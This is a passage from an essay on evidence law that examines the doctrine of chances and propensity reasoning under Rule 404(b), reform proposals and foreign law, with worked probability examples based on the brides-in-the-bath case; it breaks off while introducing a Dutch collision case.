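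Reasoning about such a case could become circular. Jurors might decide from the number of bodies that the Makins had murdered the other infants, and then treat those murders as independent proof that they had murdered this one, which would count the same bodies twice. Jurors can avoid this mistake by comparing explanations of all the deaths together and counting each body once. But to reach a conclusion about the infant named in the charge, they still have to suppose that something connected the deaths. A defender of coincidence reasoning could point to the fees, which gave the couple the same motive each time. Someone who agrees with Rothstein would answer that very few of the many people who could profit from an infant's death would kill to do so.

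Australian judges have found the two kinds of evidence hard to separate. Hamer (2018) quotes a New South Wales appeal judge on the "awkwardness" of the distinction. He also notes that courts have recognised that a defendant's other misconduct can generally support either kind of reasoning. New Zealand has a single category of "propensity evidence" for acts, events and circumstances that tend to show a person's propensity to act in a particular way. In England, Peter Mirfield's *Similar Facts* (1987) argued that the law does not really treat reasoning from disposition as illegitimate.

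None of this proves that the two inferences are the same, since one piece of evidence can support two different arguments. The classification also matters less in Australia than in the United States. According to Hamer, the Australian legislation sets the same admissibility tests for tendency and coincidence evidence, so a prosecutor has less to gain from choosing one label over the other. Under the American rule, the label can decide whether the jury hears the evidence.

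### Practical objections

The arguments of Rothstein and Marshall would apply even to a perfectly careful judge sitting without a jury. Other objections concern what happens in real courtrooms, and better procedure might resolve some of them.

Rothstein and Coleman list several objections to the doctrine of chances. Nobody has settled how improbable a coincidence must be before the evidence's value outweighs the risk of unfair prejudice, how many other incidents a prosecutor needs, or how similar they must be. Many jurors cannot handle fine points of probability, and some will think about propensity whatever the judge tells them. Rothstein and Coleman also worry that a past offender has less reason to reform if he expects the police to round him up as a usual suspect and a jury to presume him guilty because of the odds. They admit that some of these objections also apply to their own proposals.

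The worry about usual suspects also affects the probability calculation. If the police begin every investigation with people they have arrested before, an innocent man with a record will face more accusations than other innocent men. The accusations against him are then not independent, so a long list of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Andrew Morris makes a broader practical objection in a 1998 article that calls the ban on character reasoning "fictitious". He says that even where a valid inference avoids character, it is so close to the forbidden one that judges should usually exclude the evidence as unfairly prejudicial. Unlike Rothstein, he allows that a valid inference may exist. Marshall also quotes him as writing that the supposedly categorical ban has little effect on how courts decide cases.

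Imwinkelried would leave such risks to jury instructions and to case-by-case exclusion under Rule 403. The wording of that rule favours him over Morris, because prejudice must substantially outweigh probative value to justify exclusion, and a long series of unexplained incidents may be highly probative. Morris's objection is more convincing when the prosecutor has only one or two earlier incidents, which do little to make coincidence improbable but may still persuade jurors that the accused is a bad man.

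Before doing this weighing, however, a judge has to decide what counts as legitimate value. If Rothstein is right about a particular case and the ban covers every kind of propensity, the other incidents have no legitimate value to weigh against the prejudice, however strongly they suggest the accused is guilty.

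## The view that it is propensity reasoning and should be admitted openly

In the second half of his 2015 reply to Sullivan, Rothstein argues that the propensity involved is not necessarily the type that the ban exists to exclude, and he does not treat his objection as a reason to keep the evidence from juries. He thinks that judges who understand Rule 404(b) properly will often admit such evidence when it is strong, and will exclude it only when it is extremely prejudicial or proves little. He expects their rulings to come close to those of a technically correct calculation, and thinks it unrealistic to ask for more from courts whose lawyers, judges and jurors know little about probability.

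One can therefore accept Rothstein's logic and still want the jury in Smith's trial to hear about Burnham and Lofty. Hillel Bavli, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, wants the law to allow this openly. Rothstein trusts judges to read the existing rule sensibly, but Bavli thinks the rule, read honestly, forbids most of this evidence and needs an exception.

Bavli gives the example of a man on trial for arson whose five previous houses also burned down, each after he had bought insurance. A juror could reason that at least one of the six fires was probably deliberate, and that it may have been the one on trial. This reasoning doesn't require any view of the man's tendencies, which is why Bavli says only that such evidence is "best understood" as character evidence. But it is weak support for guilt, because the deliberate fire could have been any of the six. Prosecutors want jurors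 to conclude that the man burns down his houses for the insurance money, and that conclusion gives the evidence nearly all its value. If the law forbids that conclusion, Bavli expects judges to exclude the earlier fires altogether under Rule 403, because the forbidden inference would far outweigh the permitted one.

### Why the evidence might make verdicts more accurate

Bavli's argument for admitting the evidence comes from statistics. Bavli (2022), in *An Aggregation Theory of Character Evidence*, treats a person's other acts as one of many sources from which courts learn about an event by looking at similar events. Imagine that many different juries tried the same case. Bavli measures their error by squaring the distance between each jury's answer and the correct one, and taking the average. This error has two parts:

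mean squared error = variance + bias².

Variance measures how much the juries' answers differ from one another, and bias is the distance between their average answer and the correct one.

Suppose the correct award of damages is $100,000, and four juries award nothing, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000. Their average is correct, so they have no bias, but their typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about $79,000. Four other juries award $90,000, $93,000, $97,000 and $100,000. Their average is $5,000 too low, but their typical error is only about $6,300. A little bias from outside information can be worth accepting if the information makes the answers vary much less.

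How much weight the similar events deserve depends on two quantities. One is the variance of the estimate that a jury would make from the direct evidence alone, written σ². The other is the variance of the true facts from one event to the next, written τ². In the standard version of this model, the best estimate gives the average of the similar events a weight of

σ² / (σ² + τ²).

In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), for example, employees at a meat plant claimed pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. An expert estimated that this took an average of 18 minutes a day in some departments. Suppose one worker's own evidence gives an estimate of 30 minutes with a typical error of 12, while the workers' true times typically differ from the average by 4. The average then gets a weight of 12²/(12² + 4²), or 0.9, and the best estimate for this worker is 19.2 minutes. If he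 had kept careful records with a typical error of one minute, the average would get a weight of about 0.06, and the best estimate would be 29.3 minutes.

Bavli thinks evidence of repeated accidents is useful for two reasons. First, it usually concerns a question on which there is little other evidence, such as what a driver knew about the drugs in his car, or whether a drowning was a crime at all. Second, it is a strong signal, because the incidents are of a rare kind, numerous, alike and undisputed. Evidence that a man may once have committed another robbery is much less useful, because it is a weak signal and bears on who committed the crime, which witnesses or fingerprints can often establish.

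Bavli recognises that the law treats bias from judging character as especially objectionable, and he gives it extra weight. He thinks this extra weight justifies the ban on most character evidence, but that evidence of repeated accidents improves accuracy enough to be worth admitting anyway.

This argument shows when the evidence would help, but not how much hearing about three dead wives biases real jurors, and the conclusion depends on that. Mean squared error also counts a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal as equally bad. Suppose juries in a group of cases would acquit 40 guilty people and convict 2 innocent ones without the evidence, but would acquit 10 guilty people and convict 10 innocent ones with it. The number of wrong verdicts falls from 42 to 20, but five times as many innocent people are convicted. Giving bias extra weight can correct for this, but Bavli doesn't say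 how much extra weight to give it, and a large enough weight would reverse his conclusion.

### An exception for questions of chance

For this type of evidence only, Bavli would replace the ban with the ordinary Rule 403 weighing of probative value against unfair prejudice. The evidence would qualify only if a party framed the dispute as a hypothesis test in which chance competes with design, intent or knowledge as the explanation of the charged incident. Mundy's death qualifies because the jury had to decide whether she drowned by accident. Bavli uses "chance" for anything outside the accused's control, so suicide would count as chance too. An ordinary robbery doesn't qualify, because everyone agrees that somebody robbed the shop on purpose and the only dispute is about who did it.

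He needs this limit because a prosecutor could otherwise present any criminal record as a coincidence, by asking how likely an innocent man is to be suspected of robbery so many times. To show that such an argument is ordinary character reasoning, Bavli imagines overwhelming proof of the other crimes. In the robbery case, the supposed coincidence disappears, leaving only the argument that the man has robbed before and so probably robbed again. In Smith's case, proof that he murdered Burnham and Lofty would still leave open whether Mundy's death was an accident, and would make an accident much harder to believe.

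Imwinkelried, by contrast, would ordinarily keep such proof from the jury. Bavli is closer to ordinary good sense here.

But both cases in the thought experiment involve the same kind of inference. If the jurors knew that Smith had murdered Burnham and Lofty, they too would reason that a man who had murdered on those occasions probably did so on this one. The difference is that the dispute in Smith's case is over whether there was a crime, and in the robbery over who committed it. Bavli may be right that other evidence is scarcer when it is unclear whether a crime occurred. If so, his exception covers disputes in which propensity reasoning is especially useful, rather than a special form of reasoning.

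Such disputes are common, so the exception might leave little of the rule. Any defendant who says he didn't know what was in the bag raises a question of chance. Bavli expects his exception to cover many of the cases in which courts now depart from Rule 404, including drug and discrimination cases. He admits that lawyers could exploit it. Restricting it to questions of chance would keep out the robbery but not the drug cases, so a judge would also have to require a series of incidents long and unusual enough to make innocent coincidence implausible. Bavli requires "sufficiently numerous" incidents but doesn't fix a number.

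He nevertheless predicts that the exception would make courts stricter about everything else. Judges now break the rule when following it would exclude evidence that seems central to the case. They justify this by saying that the evidence has nothing to do with propensity, or by treating the permitted purposes in part (2) as exceptions. Later judges cite those decisions to admit ordinary character evidence.

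In *Goldsmith v. Bagby Elevator Co.* (2008), for example, a Black employee sued for discrimination, and an appeal court approved testimony about how the company had treated his co-workers as evidence of intent. Bavli replies that the testimony proved intent only by showing that the managers had a record of racism. With an open exception, a judge could admit the strongest evidence of this kind as propensity evidence, without stretching part (2).

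This prediction assumes that judges break the rule mainly to admit evidence that would fit the exception. Some judges also routinely admit a single old drug sale to prove intent. The exception wouldn't cover such a sale, so it would give those judges no new reason to stop.

### Goode's exception and the federal rules committee

Steven Goode, a law professor at the University of Texas, proposed a narrower exception in *It's Time to Put Character Back into the Character-Evidence Rule* (2021). He would let prosecutors use a propensity inference to prove a criminal defendant's intent, unless the defendant agrees not to contest his state of mind. In a passage that Bavli quotes, Goode says courts need a way to admit highly probative evidence of other acts "without having to engage in character-propensity denial".

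A defendant could therefore avoid Goode's exception by making a concession. Smith could have accepted that anyone who drowned Mundy did so intentionally, but insisted that nobody had drowned her. The other two deaths would then fall outside the exception, although they are Bavli's leading example of evidence too valuable to exclude. Goode's exception is looser in another respect. As Bavli quotes it, it doesn't require a series of improbable events, so one well-proved earlier sale might be enough in the case of the cocaine in the briefcase.

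Goode (2024) argues for a much larger change in civil cases, where he thinks a categorical ban has no justification. He says both the ban's history and the modern arguments for it reflect concern for criminal defendants, with little attention to how civil suits differ from prosecutions.

Bavli has since put more emphasis on tightening the rule. In *Correcting Federal Rule of Evidence 404*, Bavli (2024) asks the federal rules committee to state that part (2) permits evidence of other acts only if the chain of inferences is free of propensity reasoning. A limited exception for the doctrine of chances is now his secondary proposal, and he says the committee could adopt the main one without it. If it did, a judge who agreed with Bavli or Rothstein that the doctrine relies on propensity reasoning would have to exclude the evidence of the other deaths in the brides in the bath case, while a judge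 who agreed with Imwinkelried could admit it.

The committee had rejected a similar requirement in 2018, partly to avoid complicating the rule and partly because it considered the doctrine of chances a legitimate use. It preferred the stricter notice requirement that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2019) recommended for approval and that took effect in 2020.

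Bavli presented his case to the committee in October 2023, and Imwinkelried spoke at the same meeting about a different rule, according to minutes published by U.S. Courts. The papers for the November 2024 meeting included a report from Bavli and a memorandum on whether the 2020 amendment was keeping propensity evidence out. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2024), the chair described that meeting to the parent committee and singled out possible amendments on artificial intelligence and on Rule 609, which governs the use of past convictions to attack a witness's credibility.

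Bavli's *Trial by Character* (2026) reports a review of cases that found that as many as 40 to 48 per cent of admissions under Rule 404(b) wrongly let in character evidence, despite the 2020 amendment. The figure depends on which inferences count as character reasoning, so someone who shares Imwinkelried's view of the doctrine might get a lower figure. Even so, the finding suggests that requiring prosecutors to explain their reasoning has not been enough to make judges reject bad reasoning.

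Neither of Bavli's proposals had become a formal draft by the summer of 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) did not include Rule 404(b) on the agenda for its May meeting. The evidence amendments that the parent committee approved for public comment that year concern Rules 104 and 902, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands (2026).

### Where the law already admits propensity

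American federal law already has open exceptions in Rules 413 to 415, which Congress created in 1994 (U.S. Code, 2021). In a trial for sexual assault, the jury may consider the defendant's other sexual assaults on any matter to which they are relevant, including his tendency to commit such crimes. Similar rules cover child molestation and civil suits based on either kind of conduct.

The rules committee opposed this change and, according to its minutes, published by U.S. Courts, disagreed with the substance of all three rules. It would have preferred an exception within Rule 404 that made clear judges could still exclude evidence under Rule 403. Congress kept its own wording, but courts have applied Rule 403 anyway. In *United States v. Guardia* (1998), an appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude the testimony of four patients who were not part of the charges against a doctor accused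 of sexual abuse during examinations. The judge had feared that the testimony would confuse the jury.

Bavli's accuracy argument doesn't support these rules as Congress wrote them, because they depend on the type of crime, not the strength of the evidence. A prosecutor may use one earlier sexual assault to prove propensity, but may not openly use five earlier house fires that way, even if the fires are much stronger evidence. The exceptions also haven't made courts stricter about other crimes, since Bavli himself quotes the complaint that judges have grown "increasingly permissive". But that is only weak evidence against his prediction, because Congress didn't create exceptions for the drug, fraud and discrimination cases in which he thinks judges feel the most pressure.

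In Utah, whether prosecutors can openly use other acts to prove propensity depends on the type of crime. The state's Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine of chances in 2023. Two-thirds of each house of the legislature voted to change the state's Rule 404, and the change took effect on 26 February 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026). The Utah Legislature's *Joint Resolution Amending Rules of Evidence Concerning Crimes or Other Acts* (2026) allows evidence of other sexual assaults in a sexual assault trial, "including to prove a propensity to commit the crime charged". The state already had a similar rule for child molestation. A prosecutor in a Utah rape trial therefore no longer needs the doctrine. But if three of a man's wives drowned in Utah, the prosecutor would have neither the doctrine nor an exception, and would need another justification for telling the jury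 about all three.

England went further in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which doesn't limit propensity evidence to sexual offences. It lets a jury consider whether the defendant has a propensity to commit offences of the kind charged, unless that propensity would make his guilt no more likely. When the prosecution relies on this provision and the defendant objects, the judge must exclude the evidence if it would make the trial too unfair.

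In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal declined to set a minimum number of earlier convictions. It thought even one might be enough if it showed a tendency to unusual behaviour, such as setting fires. It also warned prosecutors not to use a defendant's record to bolster a weak case. That warning is in tension with Bavli's argument, because his model gives other incidents the most weight when the direct evidence is least conclusive.

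English judges still distinguish coincidence from propensity when they instruct juries, though the distinction no longer decides whether the jury can hear the evidence. Suppose several women who don't know one another accuse the same man of similar assaults. The jurors may consider how unlikely it is that all the women would make such similar false accusations, without first deciding that any particular accusation is true. If the jurors want to reason from his tendency to commit assaults, they must first be sure that he has it.

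Australian courts also once treated propensity reasoning as absolutely forbidden, according to a lecture in the legal journal Hearsay. In the later twentieth century, they increasingly recognised that many supposed non-propensity purposes were fictions. They began to admit the evidence as propensity evidence, but only if it was strong enough. In *Pfennig v The Queen* (1995), the High Court required it to be so strong that no reasonable view of it was consistent with innocence. The lecturer objects that this test applies the standard for a whole prosecution case to one part of the evidence.

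He illustrates the drawback of such a strict test with *Phillips v The Queen* (2006), in which six young women accused the same man of sexual offences. Each alleged that he had arranged to be alone with her at a social gathering, asked for her consent and threatened her with violence when she refused. The trial judge let the jury consider their accusations together, but the High Court called the similarities "entirely unremarkable" and allowed his appeal. The lecturer adds that Phillips committed further similar offences after he was released on bail. Excluding evidence can also lead to serious harm, although one man's reoffending doesn't prove that the test was wrong.

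Most Australian jurisdictions have replaced these common-law tests with the uniform Evidence Acts. The Acts required both tendency and coincidence evidence to have significant probative value. When a prosecutor offered the evidence against a defendant, that value also had to substantially outweigh its prejudicial effect. New South Wales removed the word "substantially" in 2020.

Some Australian decisions nevertheless set a higher standard for coincidence evidence because the section governing it refers to similarities. The lecturer says that prosecutors responded by presenting other misconduct as tendency evidence even when an argument from coincidence would have been more natural. American prosecutors have the opposite incentive under Rule 404(b), which is to present a tendency as a coincidence. In both countries, prosecutors may choose the label that makes the evidence easier to admit,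 regardless of how they expect the jury to reason.

### How much prejudice to tolerate

A law that admits propensity openly still needs a standard for excluding it, and the standards differ considerably.

| Rule or proposal | Evidence it covers | When the judge excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bavli's exception | Other incidents bearing on chance or design | Prejudice substantially outweighs value |
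| US Rules 413 to 415 | Other sexual assaults or child molestation | Prejudice substantially outweighs value |
| England, 2003 Act | Propensity to commit the kind of offence charged | The trial would be too unfair |
| New South Wales since 2020 | Tendency and coincidence | Value is not significant, or doesn't outweigh prejudice |

If probative value and prejudice are about equal, Bavli's exception admits the evidence, while the New South Wales Act excludes it. Bavli wants judges to apply Rule 403 "rigorously" and to remember that the law disfavors judging people by their character, but he doesn't ask for a different test, as some other American reformers do. *Character Assassination* proposes that a prosecutor's evidence under Rule 404(b) should have to be more probative than prejudicial, and *Preserving the Presumption of Innocence* argues for a reversed version of Rule 403. The rules committee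 has considered an even stricter standard for Rule 609, under which most convictions that don't involve dishonesty could be used to attack a defendant's credibility only if their probative value substantially outweighed their prejudicial effect. A test of this kind would fit Bavli's exception well, since he defends the exception by arguing that the evidence is unusually valuable.

Strong evidence may also be strongly prejudicial, as one of Bavli's examples suggests. He uses five arrests for drug trafficking to illustrate the dangers of prejudice. Later in the same article, he says that five such arrests seem central to proving that a driver knew about the drugs in his car.

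The lecture in Hearsay offers a partial answer. It focuses mainly on prejudice that leads a jury to convict when a correct assessment of the evidence would leave a reasonable doubt. On that view, the stronger the evidence really is, the less harm prejudice can do. Suppose a juror needs odds of 19 to 1 to convict, and the rest of the case leaves the odds even. If the other incidents have a likelihood ratio of 100, she should convict, and mistaking the ratio for 1,000 makes no difference. But if the true ratio is 5 and she takes it to be 50, she will convict someone she should have acquitted.

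This answer depends on the judge estimating the ratio accurately. In the Folbigg case, four deaths in one family looked like overwhelming evidence to people who had not properly considered other causes. A judge who made the same mistake would see great value in the evidence and little danger of prejudice, and would admit it. The jury might then have little other evidence to correct the mistake, because Bavli's argument for admission is strongest when other evidence is scarce.

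Greater accuracy also wouldn't satisfy everyone who supports the ban. Bavli lets sufficiently strong evidence outweigh the principle that courts should judge conduct and not character. Someone who thinks courts must never convict a man by reasoning from his character would reject the exception even if it produced more correct verdicts. Such a person could allow jurors to infer from the other drownings that Smith murdered Mundy only if the tendency the jurors relied on didn't count as character under the ban.

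## Whether other incidents can bear on the charged one without a link through the accused

To convict Smith, the jury had to draw a conclusion about Bessie Mundy's drowning in particular from all three drownings. Rothstein thinks nobody can do that without relying on the accused's tendency to repeat his conduct. Two examples with invented figures can test his claim. In the first, the drownings have nothing in common except the husband. In the second, a few husbands are far more dangerous than the rest.

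### Three drownings with no link

Suppose that whenever a wife drowns in her bath, there is a 10 per cent chance that her husband murdered her. The chance is the same for every husband, whatever happened to his other wives. One man has lost three wives in this way. The probability that all three deaths were accidents is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so the probability that at least one was murder is 27.1 per cent. It would have been 10 per cent for one drowning and 19 per cent for two.

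The series therefore supports Imwinkelried's conclusion that one or more of the incidents was not an accident. With 29 drownings, the probability of at least one murder would pass 95 per cent. But the man is on trial for one death, and the probability that he murdered that wife is still 10 per cent, whether three of his wives drowned or 29.

Taking account of how improbable the coincidence is does not change the result in this example. Suppose that a wife drowns by accident in one marriage in 100,000, and that a husband drowns his wife in one in 900,000. Nine drownings in ten are then accidents, as before. The probability that a man who marries three times will lose all three wives to accidental drowning is one in a thousand million million, and a juror who heard only that number would probably reject accident. Yet once three wives have drowned, it is still 72.9 per cent likely that all three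 deaths were accidents, because series of three drownings that include a murder are even rarer.

Bavli argues that the charged house fire, one of six, may have been the deliberate one. He applies the same argument to the drownings. The charged death is one of three, so it "shares one-third in that increased probability" that at least one was murder. He considers the argument weak but thinks it probably adds something to the prosecutor's case.

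In the example, the other two drownings leave the probability that the charged death was murder at 10 per cent. Going from one drowning to three raises the probability of at least one murder by 17.1 percentage points. Assigning a third of that increase to the charged death would wrongly raise its probability of murder to 15.7 per cent, because the whole increase is the probability that the charged death was an accident and that the man murdered one or both of the other wives (0.9 × 0.19).

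The one-third share would be nearly right if jurors knew from another source that there had been a murder. Suppose police find a letter in which the man admits drowning a wife but doesn't name her. Jurors can then rule out the possibility that all three deaths were accidents, and the probability that he murdered the wife he is charged with murdering becomes 0.1 divided by 0.271, or 37 per cent. It is a little more than a third because he may have murdered more than one. This increase doesn't depend on any view of his tendencies.

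Without the letter, jurors have to multiply that 37 per cent by the 27.1 per cent probability that there was a murder at all, which brings them back to 10 per cent. The drownings can't replace the letter, because the 27.1 per cent already comes from counting them.

### One husband in a million

Now suppose that one husband in a million is a killer, who drowns each wife he marries with probability one half. The others never harm their wives. Any wife whose husband doesn't drown her has a one in 100,000 chance of drowning by accident.

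Among 20 million husbands there are 20 killers, who drown about ten wives in total, while about 200 wives drown by accident. The odds that any single drowning was murder are therefore 10 to 200, or 1 to 20. On these figures, a coroner's jury that knew only of Mundy's death would have been right to prefer misadventure.

The trial jury then learns that the man's two other wives also drowned. If he murdered the wife in the charge, he is a killer, and the probability that the other two would drown as well is about one in four. If her death was an accident, there are two ways the other deaths could have come about:

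- He is an ordinary husband, and two more wives drowned by accident. The probability of that is one in ten billion.
- He is a killer who drowned the other two, but this wife happened to drown by accident. Given an accident, there is one chance in two million that he is a killer, and one in four that a killer would drown both of the others, which makes one in eight million.

The second possibility is more than a thousand times as probable as the first, so it accounts for nearly all of the denominator. The likelihood ratio is one in four divided by one in eight million, or about 2 million. This raises the odds of murder from 1:20 to about 100,000:1.

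| Wives drowned | No link: at least one murder | No link: charged death was murder | A few killers: charged death was murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 99.96% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 10% | 99.999% |

All of this increase comes through the husband's type. If jurors already knew that he was a killer, the odds that he murdered any wife of his who drowned would be 1/2 to 1/200,000, or 100,000 to 1, and hearing about two more drownings wouldn't change those odds. If they knew that he was an ordinary husband, the probability of murder would be zero, and the other drownings wouldn't change that either. The other deaths help only jurors who don't know which type he is, by showing that he is a killer.

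The tendency doesn't have to be strong. Suppose one husband in 20,000 is dangerous, but a dangerous husband has only a one in a hundred chance of drowning each wife. A single drowning again gives odds of murder of 1 to 20. Two more drownings raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1, which is much lower than before but still overwhelming. If the same number of murders were spread evenly over all husbands, so that none was more dangerous than another, the odds would stay at 1 to 20 however many wives a husband lost.

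Real evidence would rarely produce odds like these, because the example leaves out innocent explanations such as an inherited illness or a faulty water heater, which are much more common than one in ten billion.

The arithmetic shows that Rothstein is right that other incidents bear on the charged one only if something makes them depend on each other. The improbability of the series isn't enough on its own. But the arithmetic doesn't show whether that something is character. It requires only one lasting fact about the husband that affects what happens in each marriage. The result would be the same if "killer" meant a man who had made a single plan, before his first wedding, to drown three wives for their money. Whether such a fact counts as character under Rule 404 depends on what the rule means, not on the numbers used.

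### Bavli's hypothesis test

Bavli sets out the inference in statistical notation. Each incident has the value 1 if the accused caused it on purpose and 0 if it was an accident. The charged incident is α*, and the others are α₁, α₂ and so on. All of them come from the same distribution. In the simplest form of that distribution, μ is the probability that any one incident has the value 1.

He thinks ordinary character evidence works by changing the jury's estimate of μ. Jurors at a robbery trial start with no particular idea of how likely the accused is to rob people. Learning of each earlier robbery raises their estimate, and a higher μ makes it more likely that α* = 1.

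With repeated accidents, jurors don't assume that either of the other drownings has any bearing on the accused. They use the drownings to revise μ only if they first reject the null hypothesis that α*, α₁ and α₂ are all 0. Bavli then sees two routes to the charged death, one through the one-third share and the other through the revised μ, which now reflects a propensity for murder.

His notation shows how the two invented examples differ. In the first, everybody knows that μ is 10 per cent, so there is nothing to revise. In the second, jurors don't know μ. It is zero for an ordinary husband and almost one for a killer, and the other drownings show which the accused is. The link is the assumption that the same unknown μ applies to all the incidents in one man's life.

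The same issue has arisen in class actions, where a court decides many people's claims together. In *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996), 9,541 people claimed compensation for torture, killings and disappearances under Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines. A court-appointed official studied a random sample of 137 claims and used it to recommend damages for the rest. An appeals court approved this method. Bavli asks what entitled the jury to reason from the 137 claims to the others. Membership of the same statistical population can't be enough, because a court would never award damages on thousands of unrelated claims by averaging a few of them. He concludes that a propensity of Marcos's linked the claims. A standing order to his security forces could perhaps have linked them too.

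Bavli finds support in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), in which about 1.5 million employees complained of discrimination. The US Supreme Court would not let them rely on a sample, because they had worked under different store managers, and how one manager treated staff revealed little about how another did. The Court's reasoning suggests that the sample might have been admissible if the employees had shared a manager. Bavli thinks that inferring one employee's treatment from another's would then have been propensity reasoning, although nobody in the case discussed Rule 404.

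The hypothesis test is the weaker part of the model. In the example without a link, three accidental drownings have a probability of one in a thousand million million, so any statistician's test would reject the hypothesis that all three were accidents. That rejection would probably be mistaken, because it is still 72.9 per cent likely that they were. Jurors who then revised their view of the husband would be drawing a conclusion that the drownings don't support. Like Imwinkelried's comparison of frequencies, the test uses only the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

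The second example also has no point at which the drownings suddenly begin to count. The second drowning alone raises the odds from 1:20 to about 2,400:1, and a third raises them to 100,000:1. Bavli's test is more useful as a rule of admissibility than as a description of sound reasoning. It would keep out a short or ordinary series, which jurors might overrate. Once a series passes the test, jurors learn from it as they would from a record of robberies, by revising their estimate of what the accused tends to do.

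### Sullivan's line between prior odds and evidence

Sean Sullivan, a law professor at the University of Iowa, set out his theory of the inference in *Probative Inference from Phenomenal Coincidence* (2015). Rothstein, in reply, accepts that the theory correctly describes when the evidence is relevant and how strong it is, and denies only that the calculation is free of propensity reasoning. The example with the killers shows that these positions are compatible, because a likelihood ratio of 2 million can be correct and still depend entirely on what sort of husband the man is.

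Sullivan's *A Likelihood Story* (2019) sets out a general theory of how courts should find facts, including a way of telling character from evidence. He argues that fact-finders should ignore prior odds and use only the likelihood ratio. On his theory, the claimant wins an ordinary civil case if the ratio is above 1, while a criminal conviction requires a ratio of at least 10.

Sullivan illustrates the method with two cups. One holds five white marbles and one red, and the other holds five red and one white. Someone picks a cup without showing which, and you draw a white marble from it. Most people guess that it came from the mostly white cup. They don't need to know how likely the person was to pick that cup, because a white marble is five times as probable from it as from the other. Sullivan thinks that facts in court resemble the choice of cup. The accused has already made his decision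 and either did the act or didn't, so it makes little sense to ask for the prior probability that he would.

Sullivan also thinks that relying on prior odds lets prejudice affect verdicts. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), a juror in a sexual harassment case had told the others that "nine times out of ten" Mexican men were guilty of aggression towards women. Under a theory that jurors should begin with their own prior odds, this juror should convict a Mexican on less evidence than he would want against anyone else. Sullivan considers that enough reason to reject such a theory.

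He treats information as evidence if it would have been different had the accused not done it, and as prior information if it would have been the same. Suppose a blue bus forces a driver off the road at night, and one company owns 80 per cent of the blue buses in the area. It would own them whether or not its bus was responsible, so the ratio is 1 and the company isn't liable. Suppose instead that there is no ownership figure, but a logbook that is right 80 per cent of the time records one of the company's buses on that road just before the accident. Such an entry is four times as probable if the company's bus was there as if it wasn't. In experiments by the psychologist Gary Wells, people thought the company equally likely to be responsible in both versions, but they often held it liable when given the logbook and rarely when given the ownership figure.

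Sullivan reads the ban on character evidence as one application of this distinction. A person's character exists before the event and would be the same if that person had done nothing wrong that day, so it falls on the same side as the ownership of the buses. This gives the ban a reason that doesn't depend on jurors making mistakes.

The line is hard to apply to the drownings, however, because the deaths of Burnham and Lofty can fall on either side of it. If nothing links the three deaths, those two are equally probable whether or not Smith murdered Mundy, and Sullivan would not count them as evidence. On the assumption that some husbands are killers, they are 2 million times as probable if he murdered her as if he did not, which makes them extremely strong evidence. But they have that strength only because murdering Mundy would show Smith to be a killer, and his being a killer is the kind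 of earlier fact Sullivan wants to set aside.

DNA left at the scene of a murder is plainly evidence about that murder, but DNA from three other murders is harder to classify. In *State v. Jackson* (2021), prosecutors wanted to use DNA consistent with the accused's from four murder scenes as evidence on all four murder charges, under the doctrine of chances. The judge refused to allow this, and the Oregon Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

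Sullivan concedes that his line depends on how one frames the question. He imagines a motorist who says she was driving carefully when her brakes failed at random. The person she hit replies with figures showing that brakes seldom fail this way. If the court asks whether the brakes failed, the figures give the prior probability of her story, and the court should ignore them. If it asks whether she was negligent, the figures count as evidence against her, because they imply that a careful driver would very rarely have such a collision. His theory doesn't determine which question to ask. He calls this a limitation but not a flaw, since framing probably affects real fact-finders too.

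This is a serious difficulty for the doctrine of chances, though, because it is an argument about how rare certain accidents are. The case of Sally Clark, an English mother whose two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998, shows how much the framing can matter. A paediatrician estimated that one such death from unexplained natural causes had a probability of 1 in 8,500 in a family like hers, and squared the figure to get 1 in 73 million for two. The jury convicted her of murder. Squaring was wrong because two deaths in one family may share a cause, but correcting the figure doesn't settle how to frame the comparison.

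In *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, Mackor and Prakken work through two of the statistician Philip Dawid's ways of setting out the case. They assume a probability of 1 in 850,000 that two babies in such a family die of unexplained natural causes, and 1 in 1.7 million that a mother kills two babies.

One way to calculate the probability that she killed both babies is to compare "she killed both babies" with "she did not". The second hypothesis includes the possibility that the babies lived, so their deaths are very improbable under it. The likelihood ratio is 850,000 and the prior odds are about 1 to 1.7 million, so the final odds of murder are about 1 to 2. The other way is to compare "both babies died because she killed them" with "both babies died of natural causes". Both hypotheses include the deaths, so the likelihood ratio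 is 1. The prior odds already account for how rare each explanation is. They are 1 to 2, so the final odds are too. Both methods give a probability of about one in three that she killed them.

The two methods agree only because both use the prior odds. A court that followed Sullivan and looked at the likelihood ratio alone, with a threshold of 10, would convict her on the first method, where the ratio is 850,000, and acquit her on the second, where it is 1.

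Sullivan accepts a similar result in a civil example. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, and all but one have paid. A ticket agent thinks she saw a particular man jump the gate. Sullivan would hold the man liable if the court believes her testimony is honest, because it is the only evidence about him. But suppose she would correctly identify a gate-jumper 80 per cent of the time and mistake a paying customer for one 20 per cent of the time. Before she testifies, the odds are 999 to 1 that the man paid. Her testimony makes the odds that he jumped the gate only four times higher, so there is about one chance in 250 that he did.

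Prior odds can bring prejudice into a verdict, as the juror in *Peña-Rodriguez* showed. But in a doctrine of chances case, both explanations of the event are normally rare, and nobody can tell which is more probable without some idea of how rare each one is.

### The likelihood ratio for 56 collisions

In a recent Dutch prosecution, an expert reported to the court on the strength of a coincidence. A couple had been involved in 56 car park collisions over 74 months. Prosecutors charged them with insurance fraud, alleging that they had caused the collisions deliberately. The couple said they were simply bad drivers.

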